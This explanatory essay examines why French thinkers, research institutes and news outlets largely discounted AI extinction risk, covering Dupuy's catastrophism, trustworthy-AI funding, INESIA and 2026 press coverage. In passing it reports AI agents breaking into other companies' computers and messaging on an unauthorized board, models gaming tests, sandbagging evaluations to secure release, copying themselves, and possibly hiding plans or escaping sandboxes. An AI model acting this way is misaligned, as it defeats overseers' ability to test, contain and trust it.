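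Bernard Stiegler, who died in 2020, took a less gloomy view. He treated every technology as a *pharmakon*, Greek for both poison and remedy. The word comes from the passage on writing and memory in Plato's *Phaedrus*, the same passage that Alombert applies to chatbots. Stiegler worried that automation takes away people's know-how as it takes over their tasks. Someone trained to ask what know-how a technology takes away will think about the student who no longer writes, and hardly about the language model's goals.

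This explanation is well supported. Alombert, Casilli and Boullier all write about ownership, labour or dependence, and say this is why talk of extinction annoys them. But it explains only one kind of dismissal, the claim that the warnings do harm or miss the point. It doesn't imply that superhuman AI is impossible, distant or easy to control.

The critique of power doesn't clearly set France apart either. Germany has the Frankfurt School, whose members were writing about technology as domination in the 1960s, and the complaint that extinction talk hides present harms is just as common in English. Social Europe describes left-wing hostility to AI as Anglo-American rather than European. The critique seems to have mattered more in France mostly because it had less competition from other ways of thinking about AI.

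### Utilitarianism and effective altruism

In Britain, much of that competition came from effective altruism. The movement's case for working on extinction does not require anyone to think it likely. Suppose a project would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

on average. If the project costs €10 million, it saves a life for €1,250, which compares well with many medical charities, and counting future generations makes it look far better still. A person who reasons like this can take extinction very seriously while thinking that it probably won't happen.

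This style of reasoning comes from utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, which has a smaller place in French philosophy than in British. In 1981 the sociologist Alain Caillé helped to found the *Mouvement anti-utilitariste dans les sciences sociales*. The group mainly opposed the idea that people act only out of self-interest, which is a different doctrine, but its name shows that the word "utilitarian" had negative connotations. English-language moral philosophy was also slow to reach France. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, itself a criticism of utilitarianism, was published in 1971 and translated into German in 1975, but into French only in 1987.

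Effective altruism has a French association, Altruisme Efficace France, but the movement began among Oxford philosophers who were already used to multiplying small probabilities by large numbers of lives. A French student was much less likely to meet a teacher who argued that way, so France plausibly produced fewer advocates.

The explanation is much weaker as an account of what the skeptics think. Somebody who rejects utilitarianism may decide that a tiny risk is not worth acting on, but Julia and LeCun dispute the risk itself, and a person's ethics doesn't affect whether language models can plan. LeCun, the movement's fiercest French critic, is familiar with it and dislikes it because of its links with his American competitors.

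The arithmetic above also has an obvious weakness that a French critic can see without drawing on any special tradition. Nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, and if the true figure is one in a billion, the same project spends €1.25 million per life saved.

### Distrust of Silicon Valley

The French differ most clearly from their neighbours in their distrust of the United States. Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. In France, 21 percent trusted the United States, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and 71 percent did not, the highest. In Germany 33 percent trusted it, and in Britain 37 percent did. French trust in the United States was only 4 points above French trust in China, compared with gaps of 10 points in Germany and 13 in Britain.

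Only 47 percent of French respondents trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 71 percent in Germany, so part of their distrust of the United States reflects a general suspicion of authority. Pollsters also asked about the United States as a country, not about its companies, and they did so in the first months of Donald Trump's second term, so the result can't directly explain why Ganascia wrote his book in 2017.

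For the intellectuals, their own writing is better evidence. Ganascia compares American technology leaders to firefighters who start fires. In a study for the French foreign policy institute Ifri, Pajot (2024) writes that the strategies behind stories about AI include drawing regulators' attention towards long-term risks and playing up geopolitical threats to encourage investment. Ifri is an establishment think tank, so the view that warnings about long-term risk are partly a tactic has clearly spread well beyond the critical left.

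Distrust of Silicon Valley is a thoroughly documented reason that critics give, but it doesn't lead to dismissal by itself, since someone who distrusts OpenAI can think either that it is inventing the danger or that it is creating it. The French public seems to be both distrustful and worried, whereas the prominent critics mostly distrusted the companies without believing the warnings. The two groups differ over whether the companies can build what they say they are building. A critic who was sure in 2017 or 2023 that they couldn't would naturally treat the warnings as advertising. Now that models have broken into other companies' computers, the same distrust supports alarm more than it used to.

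### When Bostrom reached French readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in English and German in 2014, but Dunod didn't publish the French translation until 2017. Ganascia's book on the myth of the singularity and Alexandre's *La Guerre des intelligences* came out the same year. French readers therefore got the most careful statement of the argument for existential risk at about the same time as a refutation of its cruder versions and a bestseller that tied AI to embryo selection. A general reader could easily have missed Bostrom's separate argument that humans might be in the way of a machine with almost any goal.

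The late translation may have affected journalists and the educated public, but it's a poor explanation of the experts' views. French computer scientists read and publish in English, and LeCun was living in New York when the original came out. German readers had the book three years before French readers did, yet Germany showed the least agreement of the nine countries in the 2023 survey. One country's result doesn't prove much, but it doesn't support the idea that an earlier translation would have made the French more worried.

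### Dupuy and the certain disaster

The strongest counterexample to most cultural explanations is France's philosophy of catastrophe, one of the most developed in the world. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who trained as an engineer and taught at the École polytechnique and Stanford, set it out in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism") in 2002.

Dupuy observes that people often know a disaster is coming and still don't act. He thinks this is usually because they don't *believe* what they know, not because they lack information. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. More research would not have helped, so Dupuy thinks the precautionary principle, which tells governments how to act when the science is uncertain, addresses the wrong problem.

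His remedy is to treat the disaster as a fixed part of the future, as certain as an event in the past, and to decide what to do now from that point of view. This leads to an obvious paradox. Suppose a town forecasts whether its river will flood:

- "There will be a flood." The town builds a dyke, and there is no flood.
- "There will be no flood." The town builds nothing, and there is a flood.

Each forecast fails because people act on it. In the Bible, for example, Jonah announced the destruction of Nineveh, but the people repented and God spared the city, which left Jonah looking foolish.

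Dupuy's solution is a third kind of forecast, in which the town is fated to suffer the disaster and only an accident can save it. His model is nuclear deterrence. On his account, the superpowers avoided war because both treated annihilation as their fate, not because each calculated that the other would probably show restraint. They could keep believing in that fate only because deterrence always had a small chance of failing. If the chance had been zero, the threat would have stopped frightening anyone and so stopped working. A very small uncertainty has to remain, so that people keep paying attention to the disaster without thinking that their efforts are useless.

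Dupuy's rule is persuasive as psychology, but it has a serious gap as a general rule for policy, because people can imagine any number of disasters. A town should keep its reservoir full if it treats a drought as certain, and empty if it treats a flood as certain. If it treats both as certain, the rule doesn't tell it what to do. Somebody first has to judge which disasters are credible, and that seems to require evidence and rough probabilities.

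This gap probably best explains why Dupuy's philosophy did not lead French debate to extinction by AI. Enlightened catastrophism is a method for acting on a danger that people already accept intellectually. It works well for nuclear weapons, which exist, and for climate change, where scientific agreement is very strong. But people disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, and a reader who considers superintelligence a fairy tale can admire Dupuy's work and see no reason to apply it to AI. Effective altruists' arithmetic gives people a reason to consider even dangers they think unlikely, whereas Dupuy's method requires them to be convinced first.

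Dupuy wrote a history of cybernetics and its part in the birth of cognitive science, and in the 2000s he turned to American plans to combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the study of the mind. He warned that the engineer of the future would be a sorcerer's apprentice deliberately rather than through carelessness. Such an engineer wants to set off processes that he doesn't fully control, and counts it a success when his creation surprises him. This describes machine learning fairly well, since developers train a system and then test it to find out what it can do. Dupuy, an eminent French philosopher, gave this warning years before ChatGPT, and it is close to the worry about loss of control.

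But the remark was part of a debate about nanotechnology and artificial life. Dupuy's best-known books on catastrophe are about nuclear war, climate and industrial accidents, and his readers focused on those subjects too. Campaigners who now say that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, in the hope that nobody will build it, are using a strategy very like his, whether or not they have read him. They also face Jonah's problem, because they would look wrong if they succeeded.

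Germany's example suggests that a national philosophy of catastrophe does not make people fear any particular catastrophe. Dupuy drew heavily on two German-speaking philosophers, Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb, and Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that when technology threatens humanity's survival, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. Jonas's rule would apply to AI more readily than Dupuy's, because it covers uncertain dangers. Yet in the 2023 survey, Germans were the least likely to agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority.

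### Another end of the world

Many French readers who were drawn to warnings of catastrophe were already concerned with one other than AI. In *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How Everything Can Collapse"), a 2015 bestseller, Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens argued that industrial civilization might soon break down as energy, climate, ecosystems and finance failed together. They called the study of this collapse *collapsologie*, and the word entered ordinary French.

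The book's success makes it very hard to argue that the French are too rational, or too fond of comfort, to listen to predictions of catastrophe. It also suggests a reason why extinction by AI attracted little concern. Superintelligence probably requires decades of abundant electricity, enormous chip factories and global supply chains, which collapsologists expect to fail, so someone who thinks the power will go off in 2035 has no reason to worry about what a data centre might do in 2045.

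This explanation is plausible but undocumented. Interviews or a survey would be needed to show that readers of Servigne and Stevens dismissed AI risk for this reason, and some people surely fear both collapse and AI. The reasoning also assumes that the shortages will come before dangerous AI does. If dangerous systems arrive first, within a few years, a later collapse would not prevent them, and a society whose institutions were already failing would be worse at controlling them.

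## Why did French research institutes stay apart from AI safety research?

French research institutes mostly stayed apart from AI safety research because the state and their industrial partners paid them to work on other problems. They studied how to make AI reliable enough for factories, hospitals and vehicles, under the name *trustworthy AI*. Some of this work is useful for safety, but little of it deals with a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

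### The institutes created after 2018

Inria and the CNRS were already researching AI when the government launched a national strategy in 2018, following a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. The state put €1.3 billion into the first phase, which ran until 2022, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. An international jury chose four new institutes in April 2019. They shared 150 research chairs: 48 at PRAIRIE in Paris, 47 at 3IA Côte d'Azur, 31 at MIAI in Grenoble and 24 at ANITI in Toulouse. They also had more than 150 partners, most of them companies.

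More than 4,000 French researchers now work on AI, so the country had enough people to study loss of control, but its national research programmes focused on other subjects. PEPR IA, which began in March 2024, groups its first nine projects under frugal and embedded AI, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematical foundations of AI. Frugal systems need little data and energy, and embedded ones run inside a device such as a car. A project on trustworthy AI could include alignment, but none of the headings mentions it. Nearly two years passed between the programme's announcement and its first funding, so officials had probably chosen its broad direction before ChatGPT came out.

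### What French researchers mean by trustworthy

Researchers on trustworthy AI ask, among other things, whether a system is robust and explainable. A system is *robust* if a small change to the input, such as a sticker on a road sign, does not change its answer, and *explainable* if a person can find out why it gave that answer. *Certification* means checking a product against a published standard, and *formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Ethics committees consider whether people should use a system at all. The defence ministry's committee, for example, gave an opinion in 2021 on autonomy in lethal weapons.

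France is particularly strong in formal verification. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed CompCert, a compiler with a complete proof of correctness. A compiler translates code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert's proof rules this out for the programs it covers. French researchers also developed Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean.

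Laurent Simon, who holds a chair in trustworthy AI at Bordeaux, told a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that he trusts only what has been proved. Opecst, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, published the record of the hearing as *Où va l'IA* (2026).

### A proof about a small network

A small example shows what such a proof can guarantee. Suppose a neural network sets the speed of a warehouse trolley from two sensor readings, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It has two artificial neurons, which output zero whenever their sum is negative:

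a = max(0, 2x − y)

b = max(0, x + y − 1)

speed = a + b

The engineers want to be sure that the speed never exceeds 2.5 metres per second. Testing can't establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs of readings. But the engineers can calculate with whole ranges of readings. The value of a is at most 2, which happens when x is 1 and y is 0. The value of b is at most 1, which happens when both readings are 1. The speed therefore never exceeds 3 metres per second.

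This is a valid proof, but the limit it gives is too high. It adds the largest a to the largest b, although one needs y to be 0 and the other needs y to be 1. The engineers can fix this by splitting the range of y in half:

- If y is between 0 and 0.5, a is at most 2 and b is at most 0.5, so the speed is at most 2.5.
- If y is between 0.5 and 1, a is at most 1.5 and b is at most 1, so the speed is at most 2.5.

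Every reading falls into one of these halves, so the trolley's commanded speed can never exceed 2.5. With k equal slices, the same method proves a limit of 2 + 1/k, so the engineers can get as close as they like to the true maximum of 2 by increasing k.

The method can also prove robustness. An engineer takes a picture of a stop sign and considers every picture that differs from it by a tiny amount at each pixel. If the network scores "stop sign" above every other label for all of these pictures, no such change can make it misclassify the sign.

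The guarantee covers only what the engineers wrote down. If dirt on a sensor makes it read 1 when it should read 0, the trolley may drive into someone at 2 metres per second without breaking the rule.

### Why this doesn't answer loss of control

One obstacle is size. Each neuron in the example is either active or at zero, so a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verification software rules out huge numbers of combinations at once and can handle much larger networks, but frontier models are vastly larger still.

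The harder problem is specifying what to prove. Engineers can easily prove that an LLM gives the next token a probability between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, but this is also true of a model planning a cyberattack. To rule out the attack on Hugging Face, they would have needed a formula that distinguished it from the hacking exercise OpenAI had set. They would also have needed to describe everything that other computers and agents might send back.

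Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure who has worked with LeCun on world models, told Opecst that many of the tasks people give to AI, such as creating an image or translating a text, have no provable answer. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy director for science, said that people had been talking about trustworthy AI for years, but researchers had made little progress on guarantees for systems that learn from data.

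Simon would get around the problem by proving things about what the model produces. If someone asked whether two medicines are safe together, an LLM would translate the question into a formal language, the user would check the translation, and a proven method would work out the answer from validated research. Nobody would need to trust the model's reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Andler was skeptical because an earlier generation of AI researchers had failed to describe the world in formal terms. Simon accepted that nobody can do this for the whole world, but he thinks it is possible for a precise scientific question.

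Simon also warned that AI may write programs only to pass their tests, as beginners often do. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, where the agents were apparently trying to learn how the test would score them. He reached this standard alignment worry through software verification, without any theory of superintelligence.

His field could probably help most with the sandbox, because a sandbox is ordinary software and engineers can state exactly what it should do, for example that messages can leave through only one channel. Gerbeau would like to extend the approach behind CompCert to cryptography, communication protocols and databases, where AI-assisted attackers look for mistakes. A proof that a sandbox meets its specification would address the leaks that LeCun blames for the incident much better than ordinary testing does, though it would not cover hardware faults or stop an agent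 from persuading an employee to let it out.

### Money for industry

The state's reasons for funding trustworthy AI were largely industrial. The Cour des comptes explains that the transport industry needed embedded AI, and that frugality and trust would make French models more competitive. In the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the state budgeted a total of €221 million for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI. Embedded AI got the largest share, €65.6 million, and the evaluation and security of models got €36 million, or 16 percent of the total.

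Industrial partners reinforced these priorities. One call for projects in the second phase required companies to contribute at least 20 percent, and they gave much more. A railway company that helps pay for a laboratory has a commercial reason to want a system that recognizes signals in fog, but none to study whether a frontier model might resist being switched off.

The timing was also bad. The four institutes signed their agreements in the summer of 2020 but began work in earnest only in 2021, and the auditors say that their research plans risked becoming obsolete in the meantime. The auditors also considered the institutes' four years of funding too short. In that time, a professor can barely supervise one doctoral student from start to finish, and has a strong incentive to choose a subject that the next jury will recognize. But the delay better explains why the institutes neglected language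 models than why they neglected safety. Carlsmith published his analysis of power-seeking AI in 2021, so researchers could have taken up the question before ChatGPT.

In Britain and the United States, private foundations linked to effective altruism could support researchers whose subject no ministry or company had asked for. In France, according to the auditors, funding comes mainly from the state, the European Union, companies, universities and local authorities. There is some philanthropy, and Simon's chair belongs to a university foundation, but the chair's subject is trustworthy AI.

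Philanthropy is a plausible explanation because it would affect AI safety more than other subjects. This is still an inference, because a French foundation with the same money might have found few applicants.

### Salaries, computers and departures

Private employers pay AI specialists much more than universities can. According to the auditors, France hosts more research and decision centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country, and start-ups such as Mistral need people with the same skills. These employers also influence which problems researchers work on. For example, researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory worked under LeCun, who considered the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity ridiculous.

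But a general shortage of money can't explain why AI safety research was nearly missing from French public laboratories, since higher salaries elsewhere should have damaged every kind of public AI research. Those laboratories still do very well in computer vision and robotics. An Inria team invented Gaussian splatting, a computer graphics method that Gerbeau describes as a new world standard.

The emigration explanation has the same weakness. Gerbeau told Opecst that the brain drain peaked around 2018, then declined, and had recently tended to reverse. But he was describing researchers in general, and he represents an institute that wants to attract them. If 20 French students had wanted to work on alignment and 15 had left for London or California, the national figures would hardly have changed, but the field in France would have lost most of its future researchers.

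Public laboratories also lack the computing power to build a frontier model. Jean Zay, the main public supercomputer for AI research, performs 126 petaflops, or 1.26 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. To reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law, it would need

10²⁶ / (1.26 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 7.9 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 25 years

Supercomputer ratings usually assume more precise arithmetic than AI training requires, so the real figure might be ten times lower. But even two or three years is a long time to reserve a machine when demand for it is already more than five times the supply.

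Limited computing power is a better excuse for not building frontier models than for not studying them. Testing an existing model takes far less computing power than building one, and the experiment on the chess-playing language model needed only a small model. France also had a suitable model of its own, Bloom, produced by a project called BigScience. The auditors rank Bloom alongside its contemporary GPT-3.

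### A preference for small models

Many French researchers are not attracted to giant models. At the hearing, Ponce called it scientifically unappealing to build intelligent systems from billions of parameters and hundreds of hours of demonstrations for a robot to imitate. Gerbeau wants alternatives to what he calls gigantism, partly so that France doesn't have to follow an agenda set by foreign companies. He said an Inria robotics team had found algorithms that could run on ordinary processors at a hundredth of the cost.

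Alexandre Sabatou, one of the deputies, asked whether frugality was an excuse for Europe's small investments. Patrick Pérez, who heads the AI laboratory Kyutai, answered that robots and vehicles need small models because they can't depend on a distant data centre. That is a good reason to work on small models, but a country whose researchers avoid the largest models will have few people who study how those models fail.

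Some of the distance is conceptual. Near the end of the hearing, Senator Stéphane Piednoir recalled a video about a paperclip factory that had made a strong impression on the members. In the usual version of the story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne University, said the video showed what a stupid AI can produce, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature.

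Safety researchers would say the machine in the story plans extremely well and has a terrible goal. Calling the machine stupid doesn't make it less dangerous, and Julia's doubts about whether AI is intelligent don't make AI less dangerous either.

### INESIA

The state's main institution for this problem is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. LNE (2025) gives its inauguration date as 31 January 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together bodies that already existed. There are four of them:

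- ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency
- Inria
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a state office that provides technical expertise for regulating digital platforms

INESIA is not a separate legal entity. The general secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it jointly. The directorate also encourages companies to adopt AI, so it has a reason to want reassuring results, though the defence secretariat's involvement should provide some balance.

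The government's press kit, *Faire de France une puissance de l’IA* (Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle, 2025), presents INESIA as a way to create trust and as the first institute of its kind in Europe. It was first only within the European Union, since Britain already had one. The Cour des comptes describes INESIA's purpose as promoting safety, inclusiveness and trust, a much broader remit than preventing loss of control.

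The €36 million for evaluation and security was meant for INESIA. By 30 June 2025, five months after INESIA's inauguration, the state had not committed or paid any of it, and had not yet chosen a body to administer it. The four members could still work with their own staff and budgets. In April 2026 Gerbeau said INESIA was contributing to an evaluation programme that Inria's programme agency had just launched. He called the evaluation of models and their security a very open subject.

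INESIA's members bring useful experience, but much of it comes from testing products other than frontier AI models. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in areas such as language, images and robotics. Product testers can normally assume that a product works the same way during a test as in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests lasted. Testers of frontier models have to consider that a model may also behave differently during tests, even if no engineer intended it.

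Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA told Opecst that INESIA's British counterpart takes very seriously the possibility that models' own tendencies could be dangerous. He described models that recognize a test and deliberately do badly because a high score might prevent their release, and others that can copy themselves. The British institute therefore studies these tendencies as well as faulty products and human attackers. For INESIA to do the same, at least one of its members would have to make this work a central task, and none was created for it.

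ANSSI published a document from a summit exercise in which participants wanted to report flaws in AI models through the existing procedures for software flaws. They found the flaws much harder to repair than to report, because a model is too complex to fix like an ordinary program and an update can disrupt the versions that customers have adapted. They also considered guardrails around the model. The exercise was about security, but anyone who wanted to correct a model with dangerous goals after its release would face the same difficulty.

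### French work on severe risk

French institutions do study severe risks. Inria's Carina Prunkl helped lead the writing of the *International AI Safety Report*. The Cour des comptes counts cyberattacks and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons among the problems that trustworthy AI must address. Campus Cyber (2026), a French cybersecurity organization, warns in a note on Anthropic's Claude Mythos against giving in to anxiety but also against underestimating where AI is heading. Its immediate concern is defence, including finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them.

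In *Révolution des technologies de l’intelligence artificielle à l’horizon 2035*, a study for the Institut Jacques Delors, Barichella (2026) asks what rules and limits would keep AI under human control until 2035. At the Opecst hearing, Gerbeau mentioned loss of control among the problems with AI agents, and Chatila asked whether human control would always be possible.

Much of this work concerns attackers, faulty products or regulation. Fewer French researchers study how a model acquires its goals or how to detect when it is hiding them. Corinne Narassiguin, a senator who helped lead the hearing, said that existential risks were still very present but people had somewhat set them aside to focus on shorter-term risks.

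## How has the French press reported extinction warnings since 2023?

When AI researchers warned of extinction in September 2026, some French news sites reported the warnings without quoting any skeptic. Essays and coverage of Yann LeCun still gave skeptics plenty of space, but their view had become one among several. These findings come from a small set of articles, mostly from technology sites and news portals, so they are weak evidence about the national newspapers.

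### Two letters in 2023

On 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quotes the letter's call to step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". The business daily Les Echos published the letter in French. One of the newspaper's headlines called it a "shock" letter warning humanity about the danger of AI, and another put Elon Musk's name first.

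The letter was much less about extinction than such headlines suggest. Its signatories wrote that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and that nobody was planning for this with enough care. Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, explained in his blog post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He wrote that the likely danger comes from people who use such tools with bad intentions or without understanding the consequences. A skeptic who replied that machines have no wish to dominate would not have addressed this warning about misuse.

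French journalists had a source in their own language. Mila (2023), the Montréal institute that Bengio founded, announced in a French press release that he had signed the letter and invited reporters to a question-and-answer session. The letter also divided people who were already critical of AI, as Axios pointed out, so "for or against AI" was a poor way to sort the reactions.

The second text, published on 30 May, was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement gave no argument, so reporters who wanted to explain why anyone believed it had to look elsewhere.

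The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) noted that Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction warning and that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, had not. LeCun is French, and in June he told reporters in Paris that the idea was ridiculous. French newsrooms therefore had an eminent French skeptic to quote. This probably helps explain why he became such a familiar voice on the subject in France, though it is an inference from the circumstances.

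The international AI summit in Paris took place in February 2025, roughly midway between these letters and the warnings of 2026. Unlike the letters and warnings, a summit gives reporters official announcements to cover. Articles from 2026 can't show whether French coverage changed around the summit or only later, when AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers.

### The resignation and the essay

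On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model is trained on enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and were not saying so as a marketing stunt.

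Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed. He estimated the risk at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making a superhuman AI obey its designers. He considered the risk from current models low.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its work. He also wanted companies to coordinate and governments to reach agreements. Musk and Altman supported him within hours, which gave RTL its headline, *Dario a raison* ("Dario is right", 2026).

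### What the news reports explained

*Elles "jouent avec nos vies"*, a report by the news agency AFP on the financial website Boursorama, explains Coxon's reasoning briefly and quite well. Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the danger but are caught in a race, which they feel obliged to win despite the risk because they think nobody else will behave responsibly. AFP adds that in February the company dropped its promise to suspend development if it couldn't control the risks.

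AFP quotes Coxon, Hubinger and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for "extreme caution". All three had worked on the technology, and none was a skeptic. AFP mentions that Anthropic was preparing a huge stock-market flotation, which could make readers suspicious of the company, but it doesn't explain why a competent researcher might think Coxon was wrong.

Lautier gives more detail in *Ce chercheur claque la porte d'Anthropic*, published on Mac4ever, a site for Apple users. He reports that Coxon compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, but with a few engineers working on their laptops in San Francisco instead of in the desert. Coxon thought things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. He wanted expensive measures to avoid a global race, possibly including a temporary ban on making models more capable.

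The headline above this careful account is wrong, because Coxon did not accuse AI of "wanting to kill humans". A reader who saw only the headline would get the film plot that French skeptics like to mock. Lautier adds the familiar suspicion that talk of the end of the world always makes AI products look more impressive.

Linternaute's *Anthropic et Open AI* covers Coxon, Hinton and Amodei but, again, no skeptic. It wrongly says that Coxon resigned from OpenAI, and its summary of Amodei's plan replaces permanent access for outside evaluators with a vaguer promise of transparency.

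The 10 percent figure shows how a number can change as it passes between articles. AFP and Lautier attribute it to Hubinger. Linternaute attributes it to Coxon and attaches it to his words about the end of the decade, and so seems to have merged two statements. Hubinger's deadline is itself uncertain, since French accounts give it as "in the decade" or as the next ten years. The difference matters. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 percent risk is

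1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1 percent a year. If the deadline is the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after the posts, it is

1 − 0.9^(1/4.3) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4 percent a year, more than twice as high. Neither number comes from a calculation that anyone has published, so reporters could usefully have told readers that it was one man's judgment. Hinton told the BBC only that 10 percent did not seem an unreasonable estimate.

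The absence of skeptics may have an innocent explanation. A resignation is a story about one person and his employer, so a reporter on deadline calls the employer and reads what colleagues have posted. AFP asked both companies for comment. The story was also already widely read. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA*, published on the technology site Numerama the next morning, opened by saying that tens of millions of people had seen the posts within hours.

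### Explaining how it might happen

In the following weeks, several outlets tried to explain what the catastrophe would consist of. On 15 September, Rochefort (2026) took up the question in *IA hors de contrôle*, an article for the technology site Clubic. The site promoted it by suggesting that losing control might look like growing dependence rather than an uprising. French critics of technology have generally taken this passive form of loss of control more seriously than the active one.

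The magazine We Demain published the most detailed of these explanations, a list of five ways in which AI could kill everyone, arranged from the vaguest to the most concrete. The author thinks the later ones are also more likely:

1. A superintelligence does something that humans can't foresee, any more than a dog could imagine nuclear war.
2. The AI in the paperclip story carries out its goal.
3. An AI designs and releases a new biological agent.
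4. An AI gets into the command of nuclear weapons, or feeds false intelligence to the people who control them.
5. Humans destroy themselves, with AI speeding it up through job losses, disinformation and artificial companions.

The author gives reasons to doubt the first four scenarios but none to doubt the fifth. The author fairly calls the first one circular, because "you can't imagine it" would support any prediction. The author objects to the paperclip story on the grounds that intelligence isn't power. A machine would need planning permission for its factories, residents would sue, and activists would block the bulldozers. This is a good objection if the machine acts openly. But a machine clever enough to understand courts and protests would have a reason to hide its plans, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already exchanging messages on a board that nobody had authorized.

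The biological scenario had become more concrete that summer, when Stanford researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses and had a commercial laboratory make them, for a few hundred thousand dollars at most. The author answers that very deadly viruses usually spread poorly because their victims die too soon. Covid-19 killed less than 1 percent of humanity, and the Black Death killed a little over a third of Europeans. These figures are more reassuring about natural diseases than about designed ones, because the trade-off between spreading and killing is a tendency of evolution that a designer need not follow.

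The nuclear scenario shows how easily a catastrophe is counted as extinction in such lists. According to the author's figures, the remaining arsenals could kill nearly half of humanity, mostly through famine. That would be the worst event in history, but billions would survive. The author concludes that some of the risks deserve concern but none justifies panic.

Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) seems to be the same text, credited to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Entrevue's *Pourquoi certains experts redoutent-ils que l'intelligence artificielle puisse menacer l'humanité ?* explains more briefly that a machine could be dangerous without being hostile if someone defined its task badly. It presents the disagreement fairly but names no expert on either side, so readers can't check who believes what.

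Techno-Science's *L'IA dépendante de l'humanité pour sa survie ?* offers an argument for doubt that the best-known French skeptics rarely use. AI lives in an environment that people built, much as an astronaut lives in a spacecraft. It needs power stations, cooling and chip factories. Robots could in principle maintain all this, but they would need chips from the same factories, so one general breakdown could end the whole arrangement. The article's example is a solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859. It cites a 2017 study that put the chance of a comparable storm at between 3 and 10.3 percent per decade. Over fifty years, that becomes

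1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

at the low end and

1 − 0.897⁵ ≈ 0.42

at the high end. A machine that wanted to last would therefore have a good reason to keep people around, or at least to harden its equipment first. This is a serious argument against a machine that plans well and values its own survival. It gives less protection against one that makes a mistake, or one whose goal doesn't require it to last fifty years.

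In January 2026, the French review Le Grand Continent published Amodei's warning in full, in an annotated translation under a headline calling AI an existential risk. It later published another text by Amodei, which begins with Treebeard, the wise but slow tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two hobbits try to rouse before an army destroys his forest. The editors noted that this second text came out together with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which gave readers a reason to wonder about its timing.

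### Where the skeptics appeared

On 15 September 2026, Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* contrasted Amodei's warning with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who dismisses such fears. Huang sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, so his dismissal is no more disinterested than Amodei's warning.

LeCun returned to French coverage in early October, after his interview with Forlini. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, on the programmers' site Developpez, compares his views with Amodei's point by point. LeCun expects machines to reach the intelligence of a rat, then a dog, and only later a human, whereas Amodei expects a fast and possibly sudden rise and gives a 10 to 25 percent chance of a very dark outcome. Unlike AFP and Linternaute, the article also lists reasons why either man might be right. One reason given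 for LeCun's view, that current models struggle badly with logical reasoning, was already hard to defend after the year's results in mathematics.

| Article | Who speaks | Is there a skeptic? | Is the argument explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boursorama: "They are 'playing with our lives'" | Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki | No | Briefly |
| Linternaute: "These AI giants call for slowing its development" | Coxon, Hinton, Amodei, Musk, Altman | No | Hardly |
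| We Demain: five scenarios | The author, after quoting Coxon and Hubinger | The author's own objections | Yes |
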